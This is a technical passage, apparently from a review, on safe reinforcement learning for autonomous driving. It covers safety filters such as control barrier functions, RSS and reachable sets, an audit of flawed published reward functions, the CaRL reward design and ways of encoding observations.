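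*Replacement* lets the policy choose any action but swaps an unsafe one for a random safe action or the output of a fail-safe controller. A predicted collision can trigger the swap, but so can high uncertainty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that switches to a rule-based policy when its uncertainty estimate passes a threshold.

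*Projection* executes the safe action closest to the one the policy chose. A common tool for this is a control barrier function, a quantity $h$ that stays positive while the car is safe and may fall only slowly as it nears zero. If the host must stay at least 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead, then $h = s - 1.5v$, where $s$ is the gap and $v$ is the host's speed, and the check might require $\dot h \ge -0.5h$. When both cars drive at 20 m/s and the gap is 32 metres, $h$ is 2, so the host may accelerate at no more than 0.67 m/s². If the policy chooses 2 m/s², projection reduces it to 0.67. At a gap of 30 metres, the host may not accelerate at all. Krasowski and colleagues caution that a suitable $h$ is hard to find when the obstacles move.

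When several cars interact, a safety method must specify which ones correct their actions. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) gives each road user a weight that determines how far it departs from its preferred action to satisfy a shared safety constraint, and proposes learning these weights. RSS instead assigns responsibility in advance through its rules.

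Replacement and projection complicate learning because the executed action differs from the one the policy chose. If the policy chooses "accelerate" and the check brakes instead, the learner can credit the outcome to "accelerate", which is what the policy chose but not what the car did. Crediting "brake" is accurate but causes problems for methods such as PPO, which are designed for actions drawn from the current policy. Projection also moves every rejected action to the edge of the safe set, so the policy gathers a disproportionate share of its experience there. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, all the methods kept the system safe, and agents trained with replacement learned best on average. The experiments used a pendulum and a small simulated quadrotor, so the ranking may not carry over to traffic.

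### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis computes every state a vehicle could reach within a given time, without needing a separate formula for each type of encounter. The check rejects a host trajectory if another vehicle could be in the same place at the same time. The sets of reachable states grow quickly and, in dense traffic, soon cover the road. A car at 20 m/s that may accelerate at 3 m/s² or brake at 8 m/s² could be anywhere on a 5.5-metre stretch of road after one second and a 48.5-metre stretch after three. According to *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023), engineers usually keep the horizon short and recompute the sets frequently. Each short trajectory must then end in a state where the car can remain safe, such as stopped off the carriageway, to avoid the braking problem of the 2016 planner's one-second trajectories.

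*Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a highway system that combines this with masking. The system prevents a PPO policy from choosing lane changes that would conflict with the sets, and falls back on adaptive cruise control if no safe action remains.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assigns each state a safety value, which reaches zero when the vehicle is about to leave the set of states in which it can stay safe. A *last-resort* filter takes full control only at that point. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on assisting human racing drivers, replaces this abrupt takeover with the smallest sufficient change to the driver's input. The safety value can also be part of the reward. *Safety-Critical Human-Machine Shared Driving for Vehicle Collision Avoidance based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* (2025) penalises the policy for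 approaching the boundary of the safe set, which discourages unsafe actions but does not by itself prevent them.

Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, used probabilistic predictions instead of full reachable sets to reduce computation. The host vehicle had to turn at an intersection without signs, and could wait or pull out at one of three accelerations. The check extrapolated every remote vehicle at constant speed, with a 2-metre allowance for detection error and a margin that grew with time, and masked any acceleration that led to an overlap. The researchers recorded no collisions during training, which took 20,000 simulated attempts per network. One policy that was rewarded for keeping its distance learned to hold back, and more of its attempts ran out of time.

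The proof behind this check guarantees much less safety than the check achieved in simulation. It shows that the chance of a remote vehicle leaving a margin of $\kappa$ standard deviations is at most $1/(2\kappa^2)$, which is just under 1 per cent per vehicle in the researchers' example of $\kappa = 7.6$. The simulated cars also followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and braked for the host vehicle, which probably prevented some crashes.

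### A highway test with uncooperative drivers

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, compared several of these approaches in CARLA. Every eighth of a second, the host car could speed up, hold its speed, slow down or change lane. A check compared its distance from the nearest cars ahead and behind, in both lanes, with safe distances much like those of RSS. If only the car ahead in its own lane was too close, for example, the check allowed the host only to slow down or change lane.

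In the simplest version, one deep Q-network ranked the actions and the host vehicle executed the highest-ranked one that passed the check. Yan and colleagues' own method used up to 11 networks, so that when the check rejected an action, a network trained on the remaining actions chose the next one. They also gave the check a new way to handle cars near a lane marking, as part of a set of changes they call the mapping. In a harder version of the test, some remote vehicles forced their way into another lane as the host approached.

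| Method | Runs without a collision, two-lane road | The same, with forced lane changes | Exit taken, ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network, no check | 8.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Constrained reinforcement learning | 96.9% | 37.9% | 0.0% |
| Takeover by an IDM driver | 89.1% | 78.1% | 0.1% |
| Simple check | 100% | 38.0% | 42.3% |
| Simple check with mapping | 100% | 87.5% | 50.2% |
| Full method | 100% | 92.9% | 80.2% |

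The simple check eliminated the crashes in ordinary traffic but failed in 62 per cent of runs when other drivers forced their way across. The mapping alone recovered most of the loss, so how the check defined danger seems to have mattered more than how the policy chose among the permitted actions.

In the exit task, the host with the simple check avoided a collision in 99.7 per cent of runs but took its exit in only 42.3 per cent. With the full method, it took its exit in 80.2 per cent. The network without a check never took the exit, so it is not a useful baseline for progress here. On a three-lane road in ordinary traffic, the host with the full method averaged 7.3 m/s and did not crash. With forced lane changes, it slowed to 6.7 m/s and crashed in 13.4 per cent of runs.

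These results are weak evidence about real motorways, because the host's top speed was 10 m/s (36 km/h) and its inputs came straight from the simulator. In the exit task, the full method did not crash in 1,000 runs, which is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. It is also puzzling that the full method had no collisions in training during forced lane changes on the two-lane road, yet crashed in 7 per cent of test runs there.

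### Constrained reinforcement learning

The constrained method in that comparison has no separate check. Its designer defines a cost $c_t$, say 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and a budget $d$. The policy then learns to solve

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

The constraint applies to an average over many drives, whereas RSS and the other hard checks apply to every action. Leaving discounting aside, a policy that crashes once in every 100 drives stays within a budget of 0.01 crashes per drive, however bad the crash is.

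The usual solution subtracts the excess cost, multiplied by a factor $\lambda$, from the return. The learner raises $\lambda$ while the average cost exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise, so $\lambda$ acts as a self-adjusting crash penalty. A budget of one crash in a million drives would therefore bring back the variance problem that Mobileye identified for large crash penalties. Violations are hard to avoid even with modest budgets, as *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes of methods that add safety objectives. In Yan and colleagues' exit task, the constrained policy crashed in 60 per cent of runs.

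Zheng and Gu (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving*, trained policies for pairs of cars at merges, roundabouts and intersections. One car, the leader, chooses its action first, and the other responds. In one version, the leader takes the action with the highest estimated return among those whose estimated safety cost is within a set limit. This resembles action masking, except that a trained network estimates the cost, so an error in the network can let an unsafe action through. Zheng and Gu report higher reward and better safety than earlier constrained methods.

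Constrained learning has the practical advantage of requiring no explicit model of the vehicle or the traffic, as Krasowski and colleagues point out. So it is reasonable for limits a car may occasionally exceed, such as one on harsh braking, but it is a poor choice as the only protection against collisions.

### Objections and replies

Like the 2016 planner, the hard checks give no protection against a car that the sensors miss. Errors in measured speed also matter. If the car ahead is doing 18 m/s when the host's sensors report 20, the 43-metre gap is almost 5 metres too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore require that at least two independent subsystems be able to detect any object. If each fails once in 30,000 hours, both will fail together about once in a billion hours, provided the failures are independent, but heavy rain, for instance, can affect cameras and lidar together.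 The problem is worse for policies that go directly from camera images to a trajectory, because a distance check then needs its own estimate of where the other cars are. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still lists safety assurance during operation among the open challenges for such systems.

RSS also includes a rule for occlusion. If the host can see 20 metres of road before a bend and a stationary car may be hidden just beyond, the safe-distance formula with the cautious values above allows a workable speed of about 34 km/h. If a child might step out from behind any parked car 5 metres ahead, the same formula allows only 12 km/h, and the host would have to drive that slowly down most residential streets. RSS avoids this by considering only what hidden road users might reasonably do, so its guarantee does not cover a child who does something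 else.

Drivers on the visible road can also break the assumptions. If the front car in the 43-metre example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap is 48 metres and the proof fails. The RSS defence is partly legal, in that the host did not cause the crash. Krasowski and colleagues note that safety specifications are often weakened so that unavoidable collisions caused by others do not count as failures. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but passengers are hurt whoever is at fault, and Yan and colleagues' forced lane changes suggest how much can depend on how blame is assigned. RSS also requires the host to avoid such a crash if it can do so without causing another.

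Stricter assumptions make a car overcautious. With no limit on how hard the front car might brake, the safe gap in the example grows to 68 metres, because the host must treat every moving car as already stationary. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared two safeguards in simulated traffic with a rule-based driver. A reachable-set safeguard intervened 96 times per 1,000 km, nearly always with hard braking. A learned safeguard, which took into account what the driver would do anyway to avoid a collision, intervened 51 times and braked hard about 4 times. It also had fewer collisions, 43 against 66, and took 5 per cent less time over about the same distance. Many of the reachable-set interventions were therefore probably unnecessary. However, the learned safeguard has no formal guarantee, and the test driver was not a learned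 policy.

In principle, a check need not lower the best return a safe policy can achieve. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter as one that intervenes only when an action would take the car out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe. Such a filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the best return with the filter equals the best return of any safe policy. Real checks also reject some safe actions, and those rejections cause the loss in return.

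The same definition shows why a policy may come to rely on its check. During training, an unsafe choice earns whatever reward its safe replacement earns, so training does not discourage unsafe choices. The usual remedy is a small penalty each time the check intervenes, which also improved learning in Krasowski and colleagues' experiments. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) offers some evidence that the reliance can fade. It trained a policy to control a drifting car, and the filter corrected the policy heavily at first and much less later on. But the early corrections did not always stop large errors from building up and ending the attempt, so training still encouraged the policy to improve in a way that a perfect filter would have prevented. An engineer can measure the reliance by switching the check off in simulation and counting the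 crashes. If they rise sharply, the policy has not learned to drive safely without the check, and passengers will be at risk whenever the check fails on the road.

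## An audit of published reward functions, and two ways to repair them

Hard checks such as RSS can block an unsafe action, but the reward determines which of the remaining actions a policy learns to choose. Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined the rewards in published driving research in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2022). Of the nine rewards for which they could calculate scores, seven gave a higher score to a car that crashes halfway through its trip than to one that never leaves its parking space.

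The researchers, from Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI, collected 19 papers. Thirteen were all they could find on reinforcement learning for driving in leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and six came from respected venues that focus more on autonomous driving. Because papers often leave out part of the reward, the researchers picked ten for closer study and asked their authors for the missing details. They call this choice arbitrary. All ten papers date from 2017 to 2020, so the counts describe that period better than current practice.

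They then applied eight sanity checks. A reward that fails any of the first five has a fault, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

| Check | Driving example of a failure | Papers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A penalty for every lane change also discourages moving away from an erratic driver | 13 of 19 shaped the reward, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | A trip that ends in a crash scores more than staying parked | 7 of 9 |
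| Risk tolerance | Driving scores more than parking even for a car that crashes every kilometre | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | A car circles a roundabout to collect the reward for progress again and again | No count |
| Missing attributes | The reward pays for progress and ignores jerky braking | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both charge for the same dent | No count |
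| Trial-and-error design | Researchers adjust the weights until the trained car drives well | 8 of 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the length of a time step, so a reward per step has no known value per second | 9 of 10 |

The result on missing attributes is less firm than some of the others because it rests on the researchers' own list of eight things a reward should cover, including fuel, wear and passenger experience. They call the exercise highly subjective. A reward tuned by trial and error until one algorithm drives well may suit only that algorithm, and it favours that algorithm in any comparison with others. But tuning may also explain why Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes, since designers would have noticed them and changed the reward before publishing.

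### When a crash scores more than staying parked

The preference check compares scores for whole trips. The reward that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 is

$$r = m + 0.05\,u - 0.00002\,c - 2\,(k + l)$$

Here $m$ is the progress in metres during the step, $u$ is the change in speed in km/h, and $c$ is the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. The variables $k$ and $l$ are the changes in how much of the car overlaps the pavement and the other lane, respectively.

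Knox and colleagues scored this reward on a one-kilometre trip, without discounting. A car that crashes halfway earns 500 points for distance and 3 for having reached 60 km/h. It loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for being wrecked, which leaves 501. A parked car scores 0. The weight on damage would have to be about 25 million times larger for the parked car to score higher. In a 2020 reward by Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, the car earns 1 point for every tenth of a second at the desired speed and loses 1 point when it crashes, so a crash cancels out a tenth of a second of driving at that speed.

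This ordering matters when the policy cannot complete the trip safely, for instance in a snowstorm. A sensible person would leave the car where it is, but setting off scores higher under the CARLA reward, even if a crash is certain. When the car can complete the trip, the reward will not teach it to crash on purpose, because a completed trip scores 1,003.

### The crash rate at which driving stops paying

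A reward can rank a crash below staying parked and still tolerate far too many crashes. The risk-tolerance check finds the *indifference point*, the probability $p$ of completing the trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{complete}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Suppose that staying parked scores 0, a completed 10 km trip scores 10, and a trip that ends in a crash scores −100. If $p$ is the probability of completing a trip, driving and staying parked have the same expected score when $0 = 10p - 100(1-p)$. This gives $p = 10/11$, or one crash in 11 trips. If the crash happens halfway through a trip, the car covers 100 km on the ten completed trips and 5 km on the other. Driving therefore has the higher expected score as long as the car crashes less than once every 105 km.

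Two of the nine rewards passed the preference check, but their indifference points are much worse than this. One belongs to LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system by Cai, Luo and colleagues for driving through crowds. It subtracts 0.1 points per time step, 0.1 for each acceleration, and $1000(v^2 + 0.5)$ for a collision at speed $v$ in metres per second. On a 40-metre drive, completing the trip scores about −31, standing still for the two-minute time limit −120, and crashing about −2,342. (The appendix omits the speed term when it lists the crash as −516, but includes it in the indifference point.) Driving and standing still score equally at 25 completed drives per crash, or one crash every 1.02 km. For the other reward, which Isele, Rahimi and colleagues used in 2018 for turning at intersections, the indifference point is one crash every 0.11 km, or about one crash in six turns.

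For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk teenager would crash. They took the police-reported crash rate for American drivers aged 16 and 17, about one crash per 75,000 km, and multiplied it by 37 to account for being drunk, which gives roughly one crash per 2,000 km. Even the stricter reward, LeTS-Drive's, would favour driving by a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

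The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Both tasks involve a difficult manoeuvre within 20 or 40 metres, whereas most of the distance people drive is easier. If a car met one LeTS-Drive crossing per kilometre and the rest of the road carried no risk, the reward would break even at about 26 km per crash. Police reports also leave out many minor collisions. But neither correction is nearly large enough to close the 2,000-fold gap.

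The result also depends on how long a parked car has to wait. Isele and Rahimi's reward subtracts 0.01 points every fifth of a second, or 1 point over the 20-second limit used in the calculation. Their intersections with blocked views have a 60-second limit, so waiting there loses 3 points. By the same arithmetic, driving then scores higher on average than waiting, even if one attempt in three ends in a crash.

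### How shaping changes the best policy

A reward that depends only on the outcome of a trip gives a new policy little to learn from, so designers add hints about how to drive. These hints, called reward shaping, can make bad driving optimal.

Suppose the host vehicle loses 1 point per time step for each metre it is from the lane centre, at ten steps a second. If it moves over by a metre for three seconds to pass a cyclist safely, it loses 30 points. If it passes too close, it loses nothing unless there is a crash. If one close pass in 100 ends in a crash and a crash loses 1,000 points, the expected loss from passing too close is only 10 points. The best policy under this reward is therefore to pass too close, although without the lane-centre shaping term it would be to move over. Further training would not help, because the policy would only get better at scoring points. The shaping term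 may also hide this problem by speeding up learning at first.

Knox and colleagues recommend shaping methods that provably leave the best policies unchanged. The classic result is a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell on potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following term whenever the car moves from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

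Over an episode that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$, the potentials of all the states in between cancel out:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every state that ends an episode must have a potential of zero. Shaping then adds only $-\Phi(s_0)$ to the return, which is the same for every policy starting from $s_0$, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

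In the cyclist example, the potential could be minus the distance from the lane centre, with no discounting. The host then loses 1 point by moving out a metre and regains it by moving back, however long the pass takes. Under the condition on final states, if the shaping term has given the host 500 points for getting halfway, a crash there must take all 500 back. None of the eight papers with shaped rewards that the researchers studied closely offered a guarantee of this kind.

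### Why a heavier crash penalty can leave the car parked

Raising the crash penalty, the obvious response to the audit, can teach a policy to stay parked. If each 10 km trip earns 10 points, the penalty must be about 100,000 points to require no more than one crash per 100,000 km. But a policy that has just begun to learn may crash on half of its trips. It would then average about −50,000 points per trip, whereas a parked car scores 0. Staying parked is the best choice for such a poor driver, so training pushes the policy towards it. Once the car stops setting off, it gathers no more driving experience, so its driving never improves.

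Even a small penalty can have this effect if no term rewards progress. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues note in *CaRL* (2025) that a reward made up only of penalties, like that of the Waymax baseline, makes staying still optimal if other vehicles react to the car.

Knox and colleagues suggest two ways round the problem but did not test either. A designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, as Mobileye did with imitation in 2016, or start with a small crash penalty and increase it to the intended value as the policy improves. The second approach has the same variance problem as Mobileye's proposal, because the penalty would reach its full size just as crashes became rare.

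### Adding up safety, progress, comfort and rules

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the usual reward terms into four groups and finds faults in each.

The most common safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, so scraping a bumper incurs the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some designers scale the penalty with speed, as in LeTS-Drive, or with the type of road user the car hits. All these penalties apply only when the car collides with something, so a near miss goes unpenalised unless the reward function includes another term for it.

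Progress terms reward speed, distance or reaching the goal, and many also penalise time taken. Rewarding speed alone also rewards a car for driving the wrong way. Rewarding a reduction in straight-line distance to the goal is better, but it penalises a route that must first lead away from the goal, so the review recommends rewarding distance along the route.

Comfort terms usually penalise hard acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) or sharp steering. Nine of the reviewed papers have no comfort term. Two others penalise hard braking, which the car may need to do to avoid a crash. Rule terms mostly cover lane keeping and speed limits, and the reviewers found no reward that allows the car to break a minor rule for a good reason.

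Most of the papers add these terms together, so enough of one can make up for any amount of another. Isele and Rahimi's reward, for example, subtracts 0.05 points for each second of waiting and 10 points for a crash. If the host vehicle is stuck behind a broken-down van and there is no time limit or discounting, driving into the van scores better than waiting once the wait exceeds 200 seconds. Vehicles can also wait that long at a closed level crossing.

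Weights let designers make safety count for more, but designers usually have to choose them by hand, and the best values may change with the situation. For example, a penalty for waiting that keeps a car from dawdling on an empty road may be far too high in a traffic jam. Designers can instead estimate weights from recorded human driving, but Abouelazm and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation and varied data.

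Knox and colleagues propose expressing every reward term in money, which would give the weights a meaning. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, a trip worth $10 to the passenger is worth making only if the chance of killing someone is below one in 1.16 million. Using money opens the choice of weights to public debate, but it produces a very large penalty for a very rare event, which is hard to learn from.

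### Repair one: pay only for route completion

CaRL, a planner from the University of Tübingen, has just one source of positive reward in its CARLA version. The reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{t,i} - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the host covers during the step, so a whole route is worth 100 points. Each $p_{t,i}$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks this reward when the host drives badly:

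| Behaviour | Factor |
|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Straying from the lane centre, outside junctions | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 on the lane marking |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Being on course to hit something within a second | 0.5 |
| Exceeding $n$ of six comfort limits | $1 - n/12$ |

If the host covers 0.1 per cent of the route while driving 4 km/h too fast and exceeding three comfort limits, it earns 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.0375 points. The last two factors continue to apply for another 500 steps, or 50 seconds in training.

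Serious failures end the episode, so the host vehicle receives no further reward. They include collisions, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. The penalty $T$ is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 for the rest. Jaeger and colleagues kept it small so that a policy early in training would not get less reward for starting to drive than for standing still.

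CaRL multiplies the reward terms instead of adding them, so a stationary car earns nothing. The paper compares this with the reward of Roach, a popular CARLA planner, which adds up points for matching the ideal speed, position and heading computed by a rule-based planner. Under Roach's reward, a car stopped at a red light receives the full speed reward, and some policies learned to wait through the green phase to collect more. The CaRL reward removes this loophole because the route offers only 100 points in total.

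The comparison below used 10 million time steps of training. The mini-batch size is the number of time steps used for each network update, and the driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction.

| Reward | Driving score, mini-batches of 256 | Driving score, mini-batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With small mini-batches, the simple reward did worse, as earlier researchers had found. With larger ones, the Roach policy got stuck standing still on many routes while still earning points for position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that small batches had helped because their noisier updates can help a policy escape this behavior. The best scores of the two rewards, 34 and 38, are close given the variation between training runs. The simple reward's main benefit is that it works with large batches, which make it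 practical to train on many simulators at once.

They used this to train CaRL on 300 million time steps in CARLA, or nearly a year of continuous driving. Training took a week on one machine with eight graphics processors. The driving score rose from 31 to 64. The larger run also used mini-batches 16 times as big, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra data.

The test had 36 routes of 1 to 2 km with staged emergencies, such as another car running a red light. Roach scored 22 with its original settings, and the best imitation-learning planner scored 62. A rule-based planner still had the highest score, 73, but it received information about the staged emergencies that no real perception system could provide. All these planners relied on privileged state, and Jaeger and colleagues have not tested CaRL in a real car.

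After training for 500 million time steps, CaRL scored 91.3 on nuPlan in replayed traffic and 90.6 among IDM cars. It beat every imitation-learning planner in the comparison that had no rule-based component, and came within two points of the rule-based PDM-Closed. CaRL had trained in the same two kinds of traffic, so these scores are weak evidence of how it would cope with human drivers.

A nuPlan test always lasts 15 seconds, and under the simple reward, a host vehicle that has finished its route earns no more reward. In training, policies drove aggressively to finish early and took less care to avoid collisions. The researchers therefore changed the reward so that 60 of the 100 points were a bonus for surviving to the end of the test.

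A second version added the terms for progress, time to collision, speed and comfort in the same proportions as nuPlan's score. After a billion time steps of training, it reached 93.9 and 93.1, scoring higher than PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic. So a weighted sum can still work well, at least when it matches the test and the car can't get stuck. In nuPlan, the car starts at the human driver's speed, and replayed cars may hit it if it stops. In CARLA, where the car starts from rest, early experiments with this reward went badly because standing still earned most of the points.

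CaRL also leaves the main problem found in the audit unresolved. In CARLA, a crash halfway along the route scores 50 − 1, or 49, and staying parked scores 0, so the reward fails the preference check. The nuPlan version passes, since a car that stays parked earns 60 points and one that crashes halfway earns about 50. But even with nearly four crashes for every completed trip, driving would still score higher on average than staying parked.

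Discounting further reduces the effective penalty for a crash. With CaRL's discount factor of 0.99 at ten steps a second, the future reward lost in a crash equals at most about ten seconds of progress. The extra penalty of 1 point adds the equivalent of about two seconds, at the car's average test speed on a one-kilometre training route. A crash therefore lowers the discounted return by at most about 12 seconds' worth of driving. This small loss keeps a policy early in training from staying parked, so it is hard to increase without bringing that problem back.

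The reward has other gaps. By the audit's standard, the lane-centre factor is a shaping term, because it specifies how the car should drive. Jaeger and colleagues included it because the policy otherwise ignored the lanes. The comfort limits in CARLA are loose guesses, and the reward does not account for the delay or alarm that the car causes other drivers. A policy that always stops halfway earns the same as one that completes half of its trips and never starts the others. Knox and colleagues had already raised this objection to any reward proportional to distance, since they would much rather have a taxi cancel than leave them halfway.

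### Repair two: rank the objectives, or measure the risk

The other approach is to rank the objectives by importance, so that no amount of comfort or progress can make up for a crash. In a lexicographic ordering, the planner compares its options on the most important objective and considers the next one only if they tie. Quantities such as collision risk almost never tie exactly, so the method needs thresholds below which any value counts as good enough. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a deep Q-network by Li and Czarnecki that ranks correct lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort in this way. Li and Czarnecki had to set each threshold by hand, and a strict order cannot treat two objectives as equally important.

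Rulebooks, which Censi and colleagues proposed for planning, are more flexible. A rulebook is a pair $\langle R, \le \rangle$, where $R$ is a set of rules and $\le$ defines which rules take priority over others. The planner looks for the trajectory that violates the rules least, given their priorities. It needs no weights, and some or all of the priorities can be learned from data.

When a broken-down lorry blocks the host's lane beside a solid centre line, the host can squeeze past and risk a collision, cross the line when the other lane is clear, or wait. If the rules, from most to least important, are to avoid collisions, not to cross a solid line, and to reach the destination, the host waits until someone removes the lorry. If the last two rules swap places, it crosses the line when the road is clear, but it will also do so to overtake a slow tractor. A designer could add a higher-ranked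 rule against waiting behind an obstacle for more than 30 seconds. That would probably give sensible behaviour, but the designer would have to choose the time limit as well as the order of the rules.

It is also unclear how to train a policy with a rulebook. PPO needs a single reward number at each step. Reducing a strict ranking to one number requires weights so large that no combination of lower-ranked gains can outweigh one serious violation, and such large weights bring back the variance problem. Abouelazm and colleagues report that rulebooks have worked in planning systems, but in 2024 they still listed rulebook-based rewards as future work.

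A different weakness is that a crash penalty gives the policy no feedback until it crashes. Modelling risk explicitly addresses this. A common measure of risk is the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A host vehicle 20 metres behind a car and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision of two seconds. When this time falls below a threshold, the reward can include a penalty, for instance one proportional to the inverse of the time. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so the policy gets more feedback to learn from.

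The reviewers prefer time to collision to following distance because a low value always calls for an immediate response. But it misses some dangers. If both cars travel at 20 m/s with a 10-metre gap, the gap isn't closing, so there is no penalty, although the RSS formula with the cautious values used earlier would require 43 metres. The reviewers suggest that RSS could define risk better in rewards, and they knew of no leading reinforcement-learning system that had tried it. A risk term is also a form of shaping, and one that is too strong can discourage a firm but safe merge.

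Ranking and risk measurement are difficult to combine. A moving car always has a slightly higher risk of collision than a parked one, so if lower risk takes strict priority over progress, the best policy is never to set off. The designer can avoid this by treating every risk below some threshold as acceptable, but must then decide how many kilometres per crash are enough, which is the number needed for the risk-tolerance check.

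## What the policy is given to see: object lists, overhead images and camera views

CaRL, like most of the planners discussed so far, relied on privileged state. A real car's sensors are less accurate than that state and cannot detect a pedestrian hidden behind a van. The choice of observation therefore affects how hard the training task is and how closely it matches real driving.

### One junction in three encodings

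Suppose the host vehicle is about to turn left across oncoming traffic at a junction with traffic lights. An oncoming car is 40 metres away, travelling at 12 m/s. A van stands near the corner, and a pedestrian behind it is about to step into the road.

An *object list* has a row of numbers for each road user, giving its position, heading, speed and size in coordinates centred on the host vehicle. Other rows describe lane segments, traffic lights and the host's route. The simulator already stores these numbers, so producing the list takes almost no computation. The list leaves out anything that has no column, such as which way a pedestrian is looking. It includes pedestrians who are hidden from the host, unless the designer removes hidden objects.

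An *overhead image* shows the junction from above on a grid. For a three-lane motorway, Szőke (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control*, used images of 100 by 18 pixels whose colour channels held each vehicle's speed, its lane and the host's desired speed. Such an image can hold any number of vehicles and keeps their spatial arrangement, but most of its cells are empty and still take up memory and computing time. It also loses any detail smaller than a cell. With half-metre cells and ten steps a second, a car moving at 1 m/s shifts by one cell only every five steps. The simulator usually draws the image from its own exact data, so the hidden pedestrian appears here too.

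*Camera images* are the closest to what a real car receives. A van can hide a pedestrian, distances are not given as numbers, and a single image contains no speeds. Distant objects also look small. In an image 96 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, a pedestrian half a metre wide and 40 metres away is about one pixel wide. Camera images also take the most computation to simulate, because the simulator has to draw several for every car at every step. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by drawing road users as plain boxes, and its fastest renderer runs about 1,000 times as fast as HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator.

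### Networks that ignore the order of the list

An object list puts the cars at a junction in an order, although they have no natural one. If the list is sorted with the nearest road user first, an oncoming car and a van swap rows when the car becomes the nearer of the two. As Szőke points out, the input then jumps although the scene has barely changed. An ordinary network also has to learn separately for each row how to treat a car listed there. Eight cars can fill eight rows in 40,320 different orders, all of which describe the same scene.

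Pooling removes the order. One small network $\varphi$, with the same weights for every row, turns each row $x_i$ into a set of features. The policy then keeps only the largest value of each feature:

$$z = \max_i \varphi(x_i)$$

If the features are (0.9, 0.1) for the oncoming car and (0.2, 0.7) for the van, pooling gives $z = (0.9, 0.7)$ whichever vehicle is listed first. A second network chooses the action from $z$. Because pooling discards information, a second oncoming car with the same features would leave $z$ unchanged, and the policy could not distinguish one car from two.

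Attention uses a weighted sum instead. Each object $i$ has features $v_i$ and a key $k_i$, and the network compares every key with a query $q$:

$$z = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}}$$

If the oncoming car's key scores 2 against the query and the van's scores 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Each weight depends on which other objects are present, but the weighted sum of the features is the same whatever order the objects are listed in. In training, the network learns how to compute the features, keys and queries, so one query might come to pick out vehicles that will cross the host's path.

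Neither method helps with an object that is missing from the list. If the list holds only the eight nearest road users and a pedestrian is the ninth nearest, no network can respond to that pedestrian.

### V-Max: which choices matter most

Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues at the car-parts supplier Valeo built *V-Max* (2025) on top of Waymax and used it to compare observations, networks and training data, changing one at a time. Their policies received the eight nearest road users over five time steps, the five nearest traffic lights, ten points along the route and a description of the road. They learned by soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that reuses stored experience and adds a bonus for varied actions.

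Each test lasted eight seconds in replayed traffic. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the host vehicle did not collide, leave the road or run a red light, averaged over three training runs.

| Choice | Version | Scenarios without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No separate encoding of each input type | 70.0% |
| | An ordinary network for each input type | 87.5% |
| | Four designs with attention | 95.9–97.3% |
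| Road description | Lane centres only | 96.0% |
| | Nearest road segments | 96.2% |
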